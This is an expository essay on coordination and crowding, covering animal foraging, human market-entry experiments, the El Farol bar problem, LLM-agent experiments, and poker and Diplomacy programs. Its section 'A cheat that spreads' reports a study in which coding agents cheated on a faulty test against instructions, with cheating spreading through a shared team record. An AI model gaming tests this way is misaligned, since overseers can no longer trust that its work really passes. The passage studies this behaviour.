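Harper's ducks divided in a ratio of 1.91 to 1 on average, slightly short of 2 to 1. In most such experiments, too few animals go to the better patch, which ecologists call undermatching. They have attributed this to fighting, difficulty perceiving small differences, and unequal competitors. Earn and Johnstone, in *A systematic error in tests of ideal free theory*, showed that part of the shortfall comes from how experimenters calculated their results.

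According to the theory, animals match the food that is there at any moment. Experimenters had instead compared the average number of animals with the average amount of food. Suppose the poorer patch is equally likely to hold half a unit or one and a half, and the richer patch, independently, one unit or three. If the animals match perfectly at every moment, the share of them at the poorer patch is equally likely to be 1/3, 1/7, 3/5 or 1/3. These shares average 35%, but the poorer patch has only 33% of the food on average. Perfect foragers would therefore seem to undermatch, and the apparent undermatching would increase as the food varied more. The amount of food varies even when the experimenter supplies it at a steady rate, because the animals keep eating it.

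For Harper's ducks, Earn and Johnstone's correction lowers the predicted ratio from 2 to about 1.97, which explains some but not most of the gap. They sampled 15 experiments, mainly on fish, and the correction accounts for more than half of the shortfall in six of them. The ideal free model does better than ecologists had thought, but some undermatching remains unexplained.

People also undermatch. In *The ideal free distribution in humans*, Sokolowski, Tonneau and Freixa i Baqué (1999) seated 15 adults in a circle, each with a green sign and a red one. In every trial, each person displayed one sign and could change it until nobody had switched for six seconds. The experimenter then drew ten winning tokens, some from the people showing green and the rest from those showing red, in proportions that stayed fixed for 20 trials. With eight green winners and two red ones, the ideal free split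 is 12 people on green and 3 on red, which gives everyone a two-in-three chance of winning.

The groups moved towards such splits but did not reach them. Sokolowski and colleagues noticed that people were evening out the number of losers on each colour instead of the chance of winning. With eight green winners and two red, evening out the losers puts about 10.5 people on green and 4.5 on red, so green wins 76% of the time and red 44%. Anyone on red could have done better by switching. Groups of 10 and 20 people made much the same mistake. However, the ideal free prediction assumes that players want the highest average score. Most of the money went to whoever had won the most tokens by the end of a game, and a player who wants to finish first may not want the highest average.

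An experiment with a better incentive gave a similar result. In *The Distribution of People to Resources in a Networked Multi-player Environment*, Goldstone and Ashpole had 166 students in eight groups steer dots around a shared screen to collect food. Each piece earned one ticket in a lottery for $10. When 80% of the food appeared in one area, that area drew 73.5% of the students who were in either area. Students in the poorer area could have collected about 44% more food each in the richer one.

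In half of the sessions, the students could not see each other or the uncollected food, and they crowded into one area and left it again in waves about every 50 seconds. Goldstone and Ashpole suggest that people gave up on a crowded area without realising that many others were giving up at the same time. The rush-hour drivers make the same mistake. When the students could see everyone's position, the waves largely disappeared.

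### Entering a market

Economists study the same problem with money in place of bread. Camerer (1997), in *Progress in Behavioral Game Theory*, traces the usual version to an experiment that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described in 1988. Each member of a group decides, without talking to the others, whether to enter a market with a known capacity. Entrants profit only if their number does not exceed that capacity. Kahneman found that the number of entrants came close to the capacity almost at once, and he remarked that this looked like magic to a psychologist.

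Sundali, Rapoport and Seale (1995) studied the game in groups of 20 in *Coordination in Market Entry Games with Symmetric Players*. *The Value of Cheap-Talk and Costly Signals in Coordinating Market Entry Decisions* (Sundali and Seale, 2004) gives the details. Staying out paid 1. Entering paid 1 + 2(c − e), where c is the capacity and e the number of entrants. With a capacity of 11 and 11 entrants, entering paid 1, the same as staying out. A twelfth entrant would have cut each entrant's payoff to −1, so in equilibrium either 10 or 11 people enter. The capacity took each odd value from 1 to 19 once in every ten trials.

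In *Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games*, Rapoport, Seale and colleagues (1998) had three groups of 20 people play 100 trials each. In the first ten trials, the number of entrants missed the nearest equilibrium by 2.1 people on average. The average error fell to 0.8 in the next ten trials and stayed below one person after that. But the players differed greatly in how they decided, and these differences did not shrink with practice. The researchers also varied whether staying out brought a gain or a loss, and the number of entrants fitted the equilibrium in both cases.

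The groups gained little by reaching the equilibrium. With a capacity of 8, the 20 players would earn a total of 20 if eight entered the market, 34 if seven did, and 52 if only four did. No group moved towards four entrants. Those four would have earned 9 each, so every player outside the market would have wanted to join them, and nobody could have prevented it.

In their own experiment, Sundali and Seale asked 80 people to forecast the number of entrants before deciding whether to enter, and paid 10 cents for each forecast that was within one of the right answer. People who forecast more entrants than the market could hold entered 28% of the time, and people who forecast too few to fill it entered 75% of the time. About three quarters of choices were therefore best responses to the player's own forecast. Entry followed capacity so closely that the capacity itself would have been an excellent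 forecast in every trial, but many players never settled on it.

One reason may be that the players could announce their intentions first. When announcements were free, players said "enter" in more than two-thirds of cases, but 40% of those who said it then stayed out. They may have been trying to scare others off. When Sundali and Seale charged players half a unit for breaking their word, nearly everyone who made an announcement kept to it, and forecasts improved. In both cases, the number of entrants was no closer to equilibrium than it had been without announcements.

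### How little the players need to know

In *Coordination, "Magic," and Reinforcement Learning in a Market Entry Game*, Erev and Rapoport (1998) offered an explanation for Kahneman's "magic". Groups of 12 approached equilibrium quickly even with very little information about the game. Erev and Rapoport had predicted this from a simple reinforcement learning model. A player keeps a running score for each act, adds the act's payoff to that score whenever they choose it, and chooses each act with a probability proportional to its score. Such a player has no beliefs about the other players and need not know they exist.

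People coordinate by responding to the market's payoffs. Entrants earn little when too many people enter, which makes them less likely to enter again, and they earn more when too few do. Many crude rules will push the number of entrants towards capacity, provided they respond to past payoffs in the right direction and not too strongly.

Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, studied how individual players behave in the long run. In their game, each of six players earns $8 by staying out. A lone entrant earns $10.20, and each additional entrant lowers every entrant's payoff by $2. In one kind of equilibrium, two players always enter and four never do. In another, each player enters with probability 0.22, which makes the expected payoff from entering $8, the same as staying out.

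Duffy and Hopkins proved that people who learn by reinforcement end up in the first kind of equilibrium. The mixed equilibrium is unstable because if one player enters slightly more than 22% of the time, entering becomes slightly worse for the other five. They enter less, which makes entering better for the first player, who then enters even more. The group gradually splits into players who always enter and players who never do. Nearly the same result holds for players who also consider what they would have earned from the option they didn't choose.

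The proof does not show how long sorting takes, and earlier experiments had either kept changing the capacity or stopped after 20 rounds. Duffy and Hopkins had nine groups play 100 rounds under constant conditions. In three groups, players saw only their own payoffs and did not know they were in a game. In another three, players knew the rules and saw how many people entered each round. In the last three, they also saw who had entered.

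Two of the three groups that could see who entered sorted themselves perfectly, one permanently from round 54 and the other from round 85. The third did so for only seven rounds. The other six groups were still moving towards a stable division when the experiment ended, and knowing the rules and the totals did not speed them up. Neither learning model can explain why seeing who entered should matter, since a player's payoff depends only on how many others enter. But someone who sees the same two people enter every round can predict the next round's total much better than someone who sees only that two people entered.

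In the group that sorted itself first, three players competed for the two places. For ten rounds they averaged $6.20 each per round, $1.80 less than they would have made by staying out, until one eventually gave up. A place paid only 20 cents a round more than staying out, so with 60 rounds left the winners stood to gain $12 each, less than the $18 they had each forgone in those ten rounds alone. These are payoffs on paper, since only four rounds, chosen at random, counted for money. Duffy and Hopkins looked for similar attempts to establish a reputation in the other groups and found no clear case.

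### Where the totals miss

In *Tacit Coordination in a Decentralized Market Entry Game with Fixed Capacity*, Zwick and Rapoport (2002) changed the payoffs so that they no longer fell steadily with each extra entrant, and added an entry fee. Even the total number of entrants did not converge to equilibrium. Entry depended on the fee, the capacity and whether people stayed in the same group.

Zwick and Rapoport then sorted the players by how they behaved. Some always did the same thing, whatever the capacity or the result of earlier rounds. Some seemed to randomise with the equilibrium probabilities, and others with probabilities of their own. The largest set based their choices on what had happened before instead of randomising, in a way that Zwick and Rapoport attribute to a simple principle of strategic reasoning. So at least some people think about the other players, and a group with many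 such people can still fail to reach the equilibrium.

Camerer and the economist Dan Lovallo ran a version in which 14 people knew that a trivia quiz would rank those who entered. The top six would share $50 and each lower-ranked entrant would lose $10, so if 11 people entered, the entrants as a group would make nothing. Camerer and Lovallo reported in 1999 that more people entered when a quiz decided the ranking than when chance did. Each entrant may have forecast the number of rivals correctly and still overrated her own chance of beating them. Players with a common prior cannot all believe they are better than average if those beliefs are common knowledge.

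Even when a group's total matches the prediction, an observer can infer almost nothing from it about how the individuals reason. In Duffy and Hopkins's game, an average of two entrants could mean two people who always enter, three pairs who take turns, or six people who each enter at random a third of the time. The first two patterns both produce exactly two entrants in every round, so telling them apart requires tracking each person, as Duffy and Hopkins did. Sokolowski and colleagues similarly warn that when a group's choices match the available rewards, its members' individual choices may or may not match them.

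The close fit does not show that equilibrium reasoning is good advice either. Once a group of 20 is near the equilibrium, entering and staying out pay nearly the same, so an individual gains little by reasoning better. A player who only tracks recent totals will do about as well as one who solves the game.

### Pricing other people like a lottery

In entry games, people gain by choosing differently from others, but many joint projects succeed only if enough people take part. Joining is best if everyone else joins, and staying out is best if nobody else does, so both outcomes are equilibria and the concept of equilibrium gives little guidance. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2009), in *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, measured how people deal with this uncertainty by finding their certainty equivalents. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure payment that a person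 considers as good as the gamble.

In a 2004 working paper, Heinemann and colleagues report results for 174 people, mostly students, in Frankfurt and Barcelona, and for 86 people at a meeting of the high-IQ society Mensa in Cologne. Each person made 40 choices between a sure payment and a gamble for €15, with lower stakes in Cologne. In each set of ten choices, the sure payment rose from a tenth of the prize to the full prize. In one set, the gamble was a lottery that paid off with probability 2/3. In the other three, it paid off only if enough of the others in the person's group also gambled, with the threshold set at a third, two-thirds or all of them. Nobody learned any results until the end, and one of the 40 choices counted for money.

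About 90% of people gambled when the sure payment was low and switched to the sure payment at most once as it rose. The table shows the average sure payment below which people in groups of seven preferred to gamble, as a percentage of the prize.

| | Lottery with a 2/3 chance | A third of the others needed | Two-thirds needed | All needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | 50 | 57 | 41 | 29 |
| Barcelona | 61 | 74 | 66 | 58 |
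| Cologne | 56 | 80 | 65 | 50 |

People value bets on one another's behaviour much as they value bets on a die. In all three cities, they valued the game more than the lottery when they needed only a third of the others to join them, and less when they needed everyone. Those who were cautious about the lottery were also cautious about the games. This is what one would expect if people assign a probability to success and treat it like any other risk, as Kadane and Larkey recommended.

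Players often misjudged their chance of success. Someone who switches at the same point in a game as in the lottery is treating success in the game as a two-in-three chance. For people who switched at different points, Heinemann and colleagues used the lottery choices to estimate each person's dislike of risk, then worked out what chance of success would explain their choices in the game. They compared this with the actual chance for a group drawn at random from the same city. When success required a third of the others to join, 46% of the Frankfurt players were too pessimistic and 23% too optimistic. When it required everyone to join, 70% were too optimistic and 14% too pessimistic.

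A person could make the second mistake by failing to multiply. Suppose she thinks a group of four has a 50% chance of success when all three of the others must gamble. If she treats their choices as independent, she must give each of them a 79% chance of gambling. Suppose she also thinks the group has a 70% chance of success when only one of the three must gamble. That implies only a 33% chance for each. Heinemann and colleagues found that people's choices were consistent with beliefs about whether the group would succeed, but not with beliefs about what each of the others would do. People seem to have guessed the group's chance of success directly, without working it out from how likely each of the others was to gamble.

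A player's best choice depended on which city she was in. When the sure payment was half the prize and two-thirds of the others in a group of seven had to join, a randomly chosen group would have succeeded 13% of the time in Frankfurt, 68% in Cologne and 83% in Barcelona. A player who cared only about her average winnings should therefore have taken the sure payment in Frankfurt and gambled in the other two cities. The game had the same equilibria in all three, so she could not have worked this out by analysing the game, but she could have done so from evidence about the local players.

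Heinemann and colleagues tested a rule that needs no such evidence. It applies the principle of indifference, treating every possible number of other gamblers as equally likely, and then maximises expected value. If the prize requires at least K of the N players to gamble, the rule is to gamble when the sure payment is less than 1 − (K − 1)/N of the prize. With seven players of whom five are needed, the threshold is 3/7 of the prize, or €6.43 out of €15. The rule would have given 78% of players in Frankfurt, 65% in Barcelona and 88% in Cologne a higher expected utility than their own choices did.

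The rule also has a game-theoretic justification, since it comes from the theory of global games, in which players have slightly different private information about the payoffs. But it succeeded here because of how these players behaved. In Barcelona and Cologne, people gambled more than the rule predicts, so a player who knew this should have gambled more too.

### Changing only the source

Heinemann and colleagues could not tell whether a person who put a low price on a game thought success was unlikely or disliked depending on other people. Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes*, designed an experiment to separate these two explanations. They used two games, each with two players. In the stag hunt, each player chooses to hunt either a stag, which they catch only if both hunt it, or a hare, which either can catch alone. In the market entry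 game, entering pays off if the other player stays out.

Bruttel and colleagues measured people's certainty equivalents for taking part in each game, for lotteries with the same payoffs and known probabilities, and for lotteries with unknown probabilities. Everything else stayed the same, so any difference in certainty equivalents had to come from the source of the uncertainty or from what people expected of it.

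Bets are the easiest way to distinguish disliking a source of uncertainty from expecting the worst from it. Someone who dislikes depending on another person will pay less than usual both for a bet that her partner hunts the stag and for a bet that he doesn't. A pessimist will pay less than usual for the first bet but more for the second.

People varied in how they felt about uncertainty that came from another person, but on average they neither liked nor disliked it. Most were pessimistic in the stag hunt, where they wanted the other player to make the same choice as they did, and optimistic in the market entry game, where they wanted the other player to make the opposite choice.

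The first result fits expected utility theory better than the opposite result would have. The theory requires a person to value two gambles equally if they have the same payoffs and probabilities, whether the uncertainty comes from a die or a stranger. The average participant comes close to doing so, though an average difference near zero can hide people who lean strongly one way or the other. The result is also close to Stalnaker's view that other people's acts are simply facts about an uncertain world, but how people value such gambles cannot prove he was right about how they should value them.

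The pessimism about stag hunts can be reconciled with the optimism that Heinemann and colleagues found when everyone had to join, because their groups had between four and ten members. Multiplied across a group of that size, a small overestimate of each person's willingness to join became a large overestimate of the chance that everyone would, whereas with a single partner it would have stayed small.

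Whether pessimism or optimism is a mistake depends on what the other player does. Two pessimists in a stag hunt both settle for a hare. Each sees that she was right about the other, so neither has a reason to change her mind, and their pessimism can last indefinitely under repeated play, even if both would gladly have hunted the stag together. Two optimists in the market entry game both enter and lose money, so repeated play tends to correct their optimism, as it did in the groups that moved towards capacity.

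## Experiments with AI agents that share a limited resource

The people who filled experimental markets almost exactly to capacity made their decisions in very different ways. Copies of one AI model that read the same history may differ much less. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 examine what happens when such copies share a limited resource, and most build on a puzzle about a bar.

### A forecast that defeats itself

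*Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) describes 100 people who decide separately each week whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 of them come. They know only past attendance, so each goes if she expects fewer than 60 and stays home if she expects more. If a newspaper printed a forecast that everybody trusted, all 100 would go if it predicted 30 people and nobody would go if it predicted 80. There is no obvious forecast that they could all use and that would come true.

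Arthur simulated the bar by giving each person a random set of rules for forecasting attendance, such as "the same as last week", "the average of the last four weeks" or "always 67". Each week, people acted on whichever of their rules had the best record. Attendance averaged 60, although it varied from week to week and people kept changing rules. On average, about 40% of the rules in use predicted a crowd. Arthur points out that predicting a crowd with probability 0.4 is also a mixed equilibrium, though nobody in the simulation calculated it.

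The result depends on people having different sets of rules. Arthur asks what would happen if everyone had the same set, but does not give the answer. The same rules and the same history would produce the same track records, so everyone would act on the same forecast each week, and attendance would always be 0 or 100.

### Three or four agents at the bar

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) tested language models on a small version of the problem. In 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds, three or four agents chose, without communicating, whether to go or stay. Each agent's prompt contained the number of players, the capacity and recent attendance, along with an instruction to maximise its total payoff. An agent scored 1 if it went and attendance was within capacity, or if it stayed and attendance exceeded capacity. Otherwise it scored −1.

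Mori and Johnson compare the models with agents that decide by tossing coins weighted to fill the capacity on average. With three agents and a capacity of 1, each coin-tosser tries to use the resource with probability 1/3, and two or more try in 7/27 of rounds, or 25.9%. With four agents and a capacity of 2, each tries with probability 1/2, and the overload rate is 31.25%. In the second setting, groups of larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, while groups of smaller ones (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) did so in 53.8%. Mori and Johnson suggest that capable models overload the resource more often because they reason alike and so make the same choices.

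### What self-interest predicts

The coins are weighted to benefit the system as a whole, but the prompt asked the models to win, and these aims conflict. Suppose an agent faces three others that each toss a fair coin. If it goes, it wins when at most one of the others goes, which has probability 1/2. If it stays, it wins only when all three go, which has probability 1/8. An agent that follows its instructions should therefore go every time.

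The conflict arises when exactly two of the others go. An agent that joins them causes an overload and loses. An agent that stays home keeps attendance within capacity but also loses, because going was the winning choice that round. Staying home therefore never wins in the one case where it prevents an overload. With three agents and a capacity of 2, going is at least as good as staying home, whatever the others do.

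A better benchmark for self-interested agents is the equilibrium in which all of them go with the same probability p. With four agents and a capacity of 2, going and staying win equally often when

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = p³,

which gives p ≈ 0.65. Three or more agents then go with probability 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴ ≈ 0.57. With three agents and a capacity of 1, the condition is (1 − p)² = p², so p = 0.5 and the overload rate is 50%.

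| | 3 agents, capacity 1 | 4 agents, capacity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Overload with weighted coins | 25.9% | 31.25% |
| Overload in symmetric equilibrium | 50% | 57% |
| Overload with smaller models | | 53.8% |
| Overload with larger models | 25% to 89%, depending on the prompt | 72.5% |

Agents that pursue these payoffs competently would produce most of the gap between the models and the coins. The smaller models overloaded the resource slightly less often than the equilibrium predicts. Mori and Johnson come close to this point in an appendix, where they calculate that three agents who want as many winners as possible should each go half the time, which gives an overload rate of 50%. They set that figure aside because they care about safety. An engineer who wants to prevent overloads should prefer the weighted coins, but she should attribute the models' overloads to the payoffs before attributing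 them to a lack of intelligence.

Even the larger models' excess of about 16 percentage points does not rule out equilibrium play, because agents who meet repeatedly can settle into fixed roles. For example, three of the four agents could always go while the fourth always stays, which causes an overload every round, or two could always go while the other two always stay, which never causes one. In both cases, no agent gains by switching. The symmetric equilibrium is the natural prediction only for agents that have not found a way to divide the roles.

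### Thinking alike, or just going too often

An overload rate cannot show whether agents are synchronised. Four agents produce a rate of 72.5% if they decide independently and each goes in 74% of rounds, or if they always make the same choice and go in 72.5% of rounds.

Mori and Johnson report a measure of correlation for some groups of three larger models, which implies a typical correlation between two agents' choices of about 0.06 to 0.14. The figure for a control group of coin-tossers, whose choices were correlated only by chance, was 0.19. This is weak support for the idea that similar reasoning made the agents' choices vary together from round to round. The agents may still have shared a general tendency to go, which the measure would miss.

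If they did, the habit made them win much less often. An agent whose three rivals each independently go 74% of the time wins 41% of rounds by always staying and 17% by always going. The larger models would then have made the same forecasting error as the optimising duck in Jordan's story.

The prompts probably contributed. Many agents received a sentence describing a personality, and in four sets of runs with larger models, three agents shared the same one. Cautious agents, told to stay home when in doubt, overloaded a capacity of 1 in 25% of rounds. The rate was 70% for contrarians, 81% for agents told that patterns repeat, and 89% for optimists. The optimists were told that they expected the bar not to be too crowded, which in effect gave them a forecast. Changing the personality sentence moved the overload rate by up to 64 percentage points, while the gap between larger and smaller models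 was 19 points. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), which includes a game about sharing a network, also cautions that its results depend on the prompt, the context and the exact model.

Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs with larger and smaller models may have differed in their mix of personalities and in how they added randomness. In some runs, for instance, a program reversed 15% of the agents' final choices. They give no margin of error for either overload rate. The 72.5% rate is also hard to reconcile with another of their results. They sort all 154 agents into three types by behavior, and 19 of the 20 agents from the four-agent runs with larger models fall into the same type. Members of that type went during an overload in only 21% of rounds on average. But an overload needs at least three of the four agents, so a 72.5% rate means the average agent went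 during an overload in at least 54% of rounds. If both figures describe the same runs, one of them must be wrong.

Mori and Johnson call the three types tribes, but an agent's type depended heavily on its prompt, and most agents of the same type played in different runs and never met. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026; the version of GPT-4 Turbo dates from April 2024.

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) used the same payoffs with seven agents running tiny models, the largest about a thousandth the size of a big modern one. He reports that agents that toss coins cause the fewest overloads when capacity is below about half the population, and that varied, adaptive agents do better above that level. The coin-tossers have an advantage because Johnson weights their coins by the ratio of capacity to population, which the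 other agents do not know. Some of the other agents also have a built-in handicap. Their models forecast attendance, but outside code makes some of them follow the forecast and others act against it, so the second group goes when a crowd is forecast. With a capacity of 1, the most elaborate groups overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, compared with 37% in the symmetric equilibrium. Three agents that act against the forecast are enough to produce that higher rate, however intelligent they are.

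### Seeing what the others did

Agents in a shared system can often see each other's past choices, and an operator may be able to decide who sees whom. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) tested how this visibility affects group results. Ten copies of one small model, Qwen2.5 7B, played six games over 1,080 episodes of 20 rounds each. By default, each agent saw its own history and a summary of the group's last result. The experimenters then added up to 90 links, each showing one agent another's past choices. The table shows the group's total payoff, with later rounds weighted slightly less. In the number game, a score closer to zero is better.

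| Game | No links | All 90 links |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out whether an unknown option is good | 1,823 | 2,031 |
| Choosing numbers that add up to a hidden target | −8,640 | −5,665 |
| Stag hunt that needs all ten hunters | 2,082 | 2,408 |
| Paying into a common fund | 9,299 | 5,514 |
| Paying into a fund that needs a minimum total | 3,628 | 2,793 |
| El Farol | 192 | 125 |

More links helped or made no clear difference in the first three games, where what is good for an agent is broadly good for the group, but they hurt in the last three, where private and group interests conflict. The overall direction was consistent, although payoffs did not rise or fall steadily as the experimenters added links. The early harvest forecast did the same kind of harm to the two farmers as the added links did in the last three games.

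In the two cases with the clearest losses, the groups moved closer to the equilibrium for selfish players. Each token contributed to the common fund returns half a token to the contributor and five in total to the group, so a selfish agent contributes nothing. Judging from the payoffs, agents contributed about 13 of their 20 tokens per round without links and about 6 with all of them. They could see that others were giving little, and gave less themselves.

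In the El Farol game, going pays 10 if fewer than seven of the ten agents go and −2 otherwise, while staying home always pays 1. In the symmetric equilibrium, going must also be worth 1 on average, so the group earns about 128 over the episode. The AI agents earned 125 with all the links, and they did badly even without links. Ten agents tossing fair coins would earn about 510, and the group would earn 821 if the same six agents went every week and the other four stayed home. The summary already told the agents how many had gone the week before, so the links added only who had gone.

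The design partly explains this result. The El Farol prompt told agents that they "generally want to go", and Ilami and Heydari chose the wording and the capacity after trial runs because together they made attendance swing. Ilami and Heydari tested only one model and one crowding game, and do not claim that other models would behave the same way.

The arrangement of the links also affected the group's earnings. With 40 links, the worst layout in all three conflict games was two tight clusters joined by a bridge, where the group earned 13% to 33% less than it did under the best layout. Ilami and Heydari suggest that agents in each cluster reinforce one another's bad habits and get little correction from outside.

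### Agents that talk

Agents that can talk might agree to take turns. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed 20 copies of GPT-4o on a grid with a bar in the middle. Agents could message their neighbours, and those inside the bar learned whether it was comfortable, meaning that it held fewer than 12 agents. In all ten runs, attendance tended to settle slightly above that limit. Agents outside stood still in 81% of steps when the bar was crowded and in 39% when it was not. One agent left a crowded bar and messaged that it was making room.

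The prompt gave the agents no task and no payoff, so they had no standard by which 13 agents in the bar would be a failure. Talking did not lead them to divide the evenings among themselves, and their messages suggest that they wanted company. They invited each other along and praised the mood "despite the crowd". If agents value meeting others as well as having space, they are playing a different game from Arthur's, and attendance a little above the limit may suit them.

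### A cheat that spreads

Testing one agent alone can be a very poor way to predict what a group of agents will do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that rejected correct code. The agents were told not to write code that targeted the tests, and to report a task they could not complete. Working alone, 7% of agents running the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. In teams with a shared record of past work, 94% cheated once the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

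A sentence in the team instructions explains much of the difference. It said that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted, and when Vaid gave it to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. The teammate's example explains most of the rest. In a later experiment, the rate of cheating rose from 44% when the record contained no accepted cheat to 96% when it contained one.

A teammate's cheat could lead other agents to cheat by suggesting that cheating is allowed or by showing them how to do it, and there is evidence for both. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, so the approval mattered. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. They had seen code that passed a test no honest solution could pass.

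The agents' behavior here does not depend on strategic reasoning, because one agent's cheating does not change what another gains by cheating. The agents are responding to evidence about what works and what the system tolerates. Still, a record of agents working alone is a poor guide to how they will behave when they share a resource, much as the guard's record is a poor guide once the burglar has learned her habits.

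Testing one group is also not enough, because results vary with the problem and the model. In networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work, the share that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another team found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

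### Newer models

Other experiments confirm part of the pattern. Copies of a language model are good at choosing alike, but many have trouble choosing differently. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 models to name things such as a letter or a city. When matching answers earned a reward, two copies of a model agreed 72% of the time, compared with 31% for two people. When different answers earned the reward, the copies still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people.

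Drawing a letter at random would have been enough to avoid most matches, since two random letters match about 4% of the time. The models often reasoned that an obscure answer was best, but two copies that choose the same obscure answer still collide. They collided less when they were told to list many answers and pick one at random. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, also reduced collisions, but it made matching harder when matching was the aim.

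Some newer models are very good at choosing differently from a copy of themselves. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models by having two copies of each play each game once, without communicating. They told each copy that its counterpart ran the same model. A score of 0 means that the pair did as well as in the worst symmetric equilibrium, and 1 means the best possible joint result. In games that reward choosing differently, GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86, while several small models scored below −0.5.

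Identical agents in identical positions could not have done this. If each independently takes the first of two acts with probability q, they choose differently with probability 2q(1 − q), which is never more than one half. Something must have distinguished the copies, most likely that the experiment ran them as Player 1 and Player 2. If Player 1 takes the first act and Player 2 the second, they never choose the same act. A player number can thus replace a mediator's private recommendation, and an operator can easily supply one.

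GPT-5.6 Luna also scored about 0.5 to 0.6 in the prisoner's dilemma, where a score above 0 requires some cooperation. It was instructed to maximise its own reward. It may have treated its own choice as evidence of what its copy would choose, as embedded agents do, but the scores do not show how it reasoned.

Results on coordination more generally are mixed. *Theory of Scene* (2026) reports that identical agents acting at the same moment fail both to divide up targets and to converge on a shared one. By contrast, models match words easily, perhaps because a word is easier to agree on than a target in a changing scene. In *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026), the reasoning model GPT-OSS coordinated in 44% to 56% of pairings in games with two equilibria, about as often as people, while three other models did so in 17% to 33%. *High Volatility and Action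 Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) found that, over repeated rounds, models often began by changing their answers in nearly every round and went on changing them far more than people did, even when keeping the same answer would have helped the group. Further training made them change their answers less often.

Guessing games test forecasts of other players more directly. In a beauty contest, each player typically picks a number, and whoever comes closest to some fraction of the average wins. A player who picks the equilibrium number wins only if the others reason their way to it too. *BehaviorBench* (2026) covers 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the best of them won 17% of their sessions. Whether that is a poor result depends on the number of rivals, since six equally good players would each win about 17%.

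Stronger models outplay weaker ones. *GENSTRAT* (2026) tested ten models on newly invented card, board and market games and found that their ranking stayed much the same from game to game. Stronger models also claimed more of each deal in a negotiation. But skill at beating rivals does not stop a group from overloading a shared resource. Under Mori and Johnson's payoffs, four perfect players in the symmetric equilibrium would overload it more often than not.

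None of these experiments tests groups of current frontier models in a repeated crowding game. Sinishaw and colleagues ran one-round congestion games with teams of agents, but left out GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash because of the cost. Most of the 11 smaller models they tested did worse than the equilibrium benchmark when agents had two acts to choose from, and nearly all did when agents had three.

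## Game-playing programs and algorithms in use

The experiments with language models had no real stakes, but poker and Diplomacy programs have played against skilled people who were trying to beat them. Pricing software and navigation apps affect what drivers pay for fuel and which roads they take.

### Poker

A poker player who bets only on good hands reveals them by betting. Suppose there are 2 chips in the pot, and Ann is equally likely to hold a hand that is sure to win or one that is sure to lose. She can bet 2 more chips, and Bob, who can't see her hand, can match the bet or give up the pot. If she bets only on winning hands, he gives up every time she bets, and she averages 1 chip. If she bets on every hand, he matches every time, and she again averages 1. Her equilibrium strategy is to bet on every winning hand and half of the losing ones, which earns her an average of 1.5 chips whatever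 he does.

Real poker has too many situations to work this out by hand, so programs learn by self-play, which means practising against copies of themselves. At each decision, they use a close relative of Hart and Mas-Colell's regret matching. Suppose that after many hands neither copy has any regret left. Then no fixed strategy would have earned either copy more against the other's average play. Each average strategy therefore limits the other side to the payoff it actually got, so the two form an equilibrium.

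In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues used a method of this kind to find an almost exact solution to a two-player version of poker with fixed bet sizes. In 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of a two-player version with no limit on bets.

The structure of the game explains much of this success. Two-player poker is zero-sum, so an equilibrium strategy gives the same kind of guarantee as the guard's mixture of doors. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that in a balanced game, a player using such a strategy won't lose on average. Having several equilibria doesn't matter in a two-player zero-sum game, because any equilibrium strategy for one side is in equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

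Like the guard, a player who plays safe can miss gains when the opponent plays badly. If Bob gives up whenever Ann bets, she could earn 2 chips a hand by always betting, but her equilibrium strategy still earns only 1.5.

### Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. A player's units can support another player's attack. Only one player can win outright, but winning without help is nearly impossible. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they can only signal their intentions through their moves.

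The two-player guarantee doesn't apply here because the other six players may work together against the program. People also use only some of the many possible conventions for cooperating. Copies of a program can settle on one that works perfectly among themselves but that no one else understands. Bakhtin and colleagues compare this with language, since a program that learned to communicate only with its copies would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

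An earlier program, DORA, learned entirely by self-play. It was better than any human at a two-player version of Diplomacy but did poorly in the full game unless it played with copies of itself. Self-play has worked in six-player poker, which also lacks the guarantee that self-play has in two-player zero-sum games, so the need to cooperate seems to be a bigger obstacle than the number of players.

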